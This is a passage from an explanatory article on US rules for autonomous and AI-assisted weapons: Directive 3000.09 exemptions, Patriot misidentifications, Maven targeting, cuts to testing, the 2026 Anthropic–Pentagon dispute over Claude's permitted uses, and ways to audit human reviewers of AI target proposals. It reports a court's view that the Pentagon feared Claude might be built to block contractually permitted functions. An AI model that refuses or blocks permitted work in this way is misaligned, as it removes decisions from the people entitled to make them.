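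However, the directive does not state minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It only makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on them. It also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fires makes no unintended engagements but does not meet its objectives either. But what looks acceptable depends on the measure, and an official defending Patriot's record in 2003 could cite a lower error rate by counting errors per sortie instead of per engagement.

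### Which weapons escape senior review

Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding.

Before a weapon is fielded, officials must verify that tests have assessed its reliability in realistic conditions and that someone is monitoring changes in its environment, data and use. A substantial change to the algorithms, intended targets or operating environment can require a new review.

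| System | Senior review | The directive's testing rules |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Required, unless an exemption below applies | Apply |
| Supervised automatic defence of a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attack | Not required | Apply |
| A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Not required | Apply |
| Software that only proposes targets | Not required | Probably do not apply |

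Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the exemption for supervised defence. The exemption depends on the intended target, so a battery meant to shoot down missiles can qualify even if its software sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles. The exemption is justified in that a delay in fielding such a weapon can leave soldiers exposed, but it also means that senior officials need not review the kind of weapon that killed three allied airmen in 2003.

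The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive.

The rules may soon change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the presidential memorandum of June 2026, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risk to American and allied forces if the update compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.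 Besides speed, the memorandum calls for AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

### Target lists and the law of war

The directive covers weapons that use software to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank the ones the operator has selected, so it would apply to a targeting program built into a ship's missile system. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven's position is less clear because it can propose targets for many different weapons.

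If the Pentagon counted Maven as part of a weapon system, the directive's rules on testing, displays and operator training would apply. The program would still not need senior review as long as a person selected each target, because the system would be semi-autonomous.

The law of war applies to the people who attack, whether or not their software counts as a weapon. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations.

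The duty is therefore much less demanding for a battery crew under attack than for a planner with several weeks. It is less clear how far a force can plead lack of time if it chose the pace itself. The attack at Minab came on the first day of a war whose timing Washington had helped to choose, and the UN fact-finding mission thought that the United States had not done everything feasible there. Software can also raise the standard by making once impracticable checks feasible, such as comparing pictures of thousands of sites overnight.

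But the duty sets no limit on software errors and no minimum number of reviewers. Other Pentagon guidance on AI fills only part of that gap. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets of "responsible AI", including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described it as a memo rather than a binding department instruction.

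KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review Czyz directed of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. The Pentagon had also filled only three of ten posts in the division that helps teach staff about the tenets. The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, a force could easily miss a drop in accuracy like the one in Maven's models between Afghanistan and the Philippines.

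In April the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on how forces choose targets. The document contrasts current practice, with a human in the loop, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Those future systems would put the human on the loop. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human control, according to *Bloomberg*, Mail.ru's Russian summary of the same report. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

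### Fewer testers and faster approval

The directive gives the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, a large part in setting test standards and deciding what retesting a changed weapon needs. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. The Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, and a temporary law keeps defence funding at 2026 levels until 11 December (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026).

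The armed services run many tests themselves, so halving this office's staff does not necessarily halve the number of tests. The main loss is likely to be independent judgment. A former director of the office, for example, criticised the Army's training standard for Patriot crews.

Hegseth has pushed for faster deployment of AI. A January 2026 memo said the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force. That same month, he told officials to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

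A later memo covers weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions and generally finish legal reviews within ten days, according to the official summary reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. They should not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

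An official who denies a request must send a written reason to a task force. The summary mentions no similar duty for approvals, which gives a hesitant official an incentive to approve. However, the memo allows interim or conditional approval only when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable, and it does not change the rules on when forces may use these weapons.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots to the whole military. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon wants the command to begin work by October 2027. The project's leaders wrote in a memo that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has (reported in Vincent, 2026, *Internal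 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

In October the same leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the military buys in larger numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is the most realistic test, but it reveals missed targets much better than misidentified ones. Soldiers soon learn that a drone missed a truck, but they may never learn that a truck it hit belonged to a farmer.

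Officials have serious reasons to hurry. The April doctrine argues that the speed of future wars and rivals' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems. Drones already cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times. Testing can also lead to deaths if it delays a defence that works. If a new counter-drone weapon would save two soldiers a month, six more months of testing would lead to 12 deaths, and would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 12 deaths from the weapon's mistakes.

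The argument against delaying deployment for testing is weaker for software that proposes targets for planned strikes. Delaying it does not usually leave soldiers without a defence, and analysts can keep using the older method while testing continues.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who judges reliability

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic over who decides whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. It argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely on their own, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the military operates.

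Anthropic's argument was about reliability and the Pentagon's was about authority, so the Pentagon could agree that Claude is not ready to choose targets and still refuse to let a supplier make that decision. An official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". But the April doctrine says that it might one day have to, so permission to use Claude in weapons that do this matters even if none uses it now.

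Anthropic and the Pentagon may each know things the other doesn't. Anthropic can study how its model fails, but may not see the secret conditions in which forces would use the model. The Pentagon can test the whole weapon with its crew, and its commanders answer for the result. But the Pentagon is also the one in a hurry, and it is shrinking its independent test office.

A supplier's ban, too, rules out well-tested uses along with reckless ones, and its scope can be unclear. Just Security noted that the directive's definitions became part of the dispute, but the directive does not define a "fully autonomous" category. Its definition of autonomous weapons includes those an operator can override, so people could disagree over whether Anthropic's ban covered a weapon with a human on the loop.

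The courts had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic lawfully:

- **27 February:** President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries.
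- **26 March:** Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.
- **27 August:** Lin ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.
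- **25 September:** A federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case, which concerned a different rule on supply chain risks.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to block functions the contract allowed. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the decision "completely validates the Department's position". Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and was considering further review.

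Neither court ruled on whether Claude is accurate enough to choose targets. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The Pentagon can therefore decide that question itself in practice, by buying from companies that accept its terms.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. It also bars vendors from disabling deployed models without government approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This protects troops from losing a tool in the middle of an operation, but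 a company that discovers a dangerous fault also needs that approval before it can switch the model off.

### Measuring and protecting human review

A force that wants to keep its reliance on software within tested limits also has to test the people who check the software. The most direct way would be to plant false targets and record whether the checkers catch them. Airport security already uses a similar method, called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

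In a targeting cell that receives 1,000 proposals a day, planting one false target in every 50 would give 20 tests a day and 250 in less than two weeks. A planted target could reach a real strike list, so it would be safer to start with exercises. No armed force appears to have published results from such a test.

A minimum review time would prevent approvals like the 20-second checks reported in Gaza, and it would need fewer people than one might expect. If each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran had required ten minutes, the work would have taken:

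1,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 167 hours

Fourteen people could do that in a 12-hour shift. But reviewers can wait out a fixed minimum review time without looking at the evidence, and such a minimum would be unworkable for missile defence.

A limit on targets per reviewer is more flexible than a minimum time per target. A limit of 72 targets in a 12-hour shift also allows ten minutes each on average, but a reviewer can spend two minutes on a radar in the desert and 40 on a building in a town. American laboratory rules set a similar limit in medicine. A technician may screen no more than 100 cervical smear slides by eye in a day, and a second person must recheck at least a tenth of the cases the technician finds normal. There is little public evidence that armed forces have tried either a minimum time or a limit on targets per reviewer. A commander under pressure could evade such a limit by adding reviewers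 who don't know the work.

Requiring reviewers to log their reasons for approval would probably help later investigations more than it would improve the reviews. Telling pilots they were accountable made little difference in the flight-simulator experiment, and reviewers can easily fall back on stock phrases when writing their reasons. An automatic log of which images a reviewer opened, and for how long, would be harder to fake and would take none of the reviewer's time.

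Retesting after conditions change is the only one of these proposals that American rules already require, and they clearly require it only for weapons. Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. Maven's models lost accuracy in the Philippines because the terrain was different, so a rule that required retesting only when developers altered the software would not cover this problem.

Regular sampling could catch a drop in a program's precision. Suppose tests have shown that 90% of its marks are correct, and each week independent analysts who have not seen its scores investigate 100 marks chosen at random. If precision has not changed, they will usually find between 84 and 96 correct. Finding only 75 correct would be strong evidence that precision had fallen, and commanders could suspend the program until they knew why.

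The Senate Armed Services Committee has put some of these ideas into its version of the 2027 defence bill. According to Liang, the bill would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to record the data and logic used to select targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses. Such a record might have helped the Patriot crews in Kuwait, whom nobody told about the false tracks in Jordan. The Pentagon would have to assess how AI affects soldiers' skills. The bill would make the test office responsible for checking that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget.

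The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon than the Senate bill does. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate has not taken up its own. Greenberg Traurig reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress does not finish work on them by 3 January 2027.

### The United Nations talks

International rules are further away. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that a growing number of states and campaign groups wanted regulation or a ban. The talks mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so a treaty might not cover programs such as Lavender and Maven.
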